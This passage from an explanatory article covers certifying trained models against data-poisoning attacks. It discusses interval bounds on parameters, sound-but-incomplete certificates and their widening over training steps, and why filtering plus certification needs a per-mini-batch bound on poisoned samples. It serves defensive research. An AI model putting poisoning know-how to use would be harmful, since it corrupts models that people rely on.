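If the model predicts "yes" whenever w is positive, this calculation proves that the attacker can't change the answer to "no". But the calculated range is wider than the true range of 0.085 to 0.425, because a low weight and a high clean gradient can't occur together. If w had to exceed 0.05 for the model to predict "yes", the prediction would still be safe, but this calculation couldn't prove it.

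Sosnin and colleagues describe such certificates as sound but incomplete, meaning that every certified prediction is safe but some safe predictions may go uncertified. They also use optimization methods that give tighter ranges than this simple interval calculation. Related work applied one of these methods to only a single training step, and Sosnin and colleagues extend the analysis to several. The ranges tend to widen with each step, which makes long training runs harder to certify.

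A defender could in principle combine the two approaches by filtering the data and then certifying the model against the poisoned samples that remain. The certificate would require a reliable upper limit on how many remain in any mini-batch, which the detectors above don't provide. An average is not enough because the number varies between mini-batches. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a mini-batch of 128 contains 1.3 poisoned samples on average, but one pass through CIFAR-10 uses 391 mini-batches, and there is a 98% chance that at least one contains five or more.
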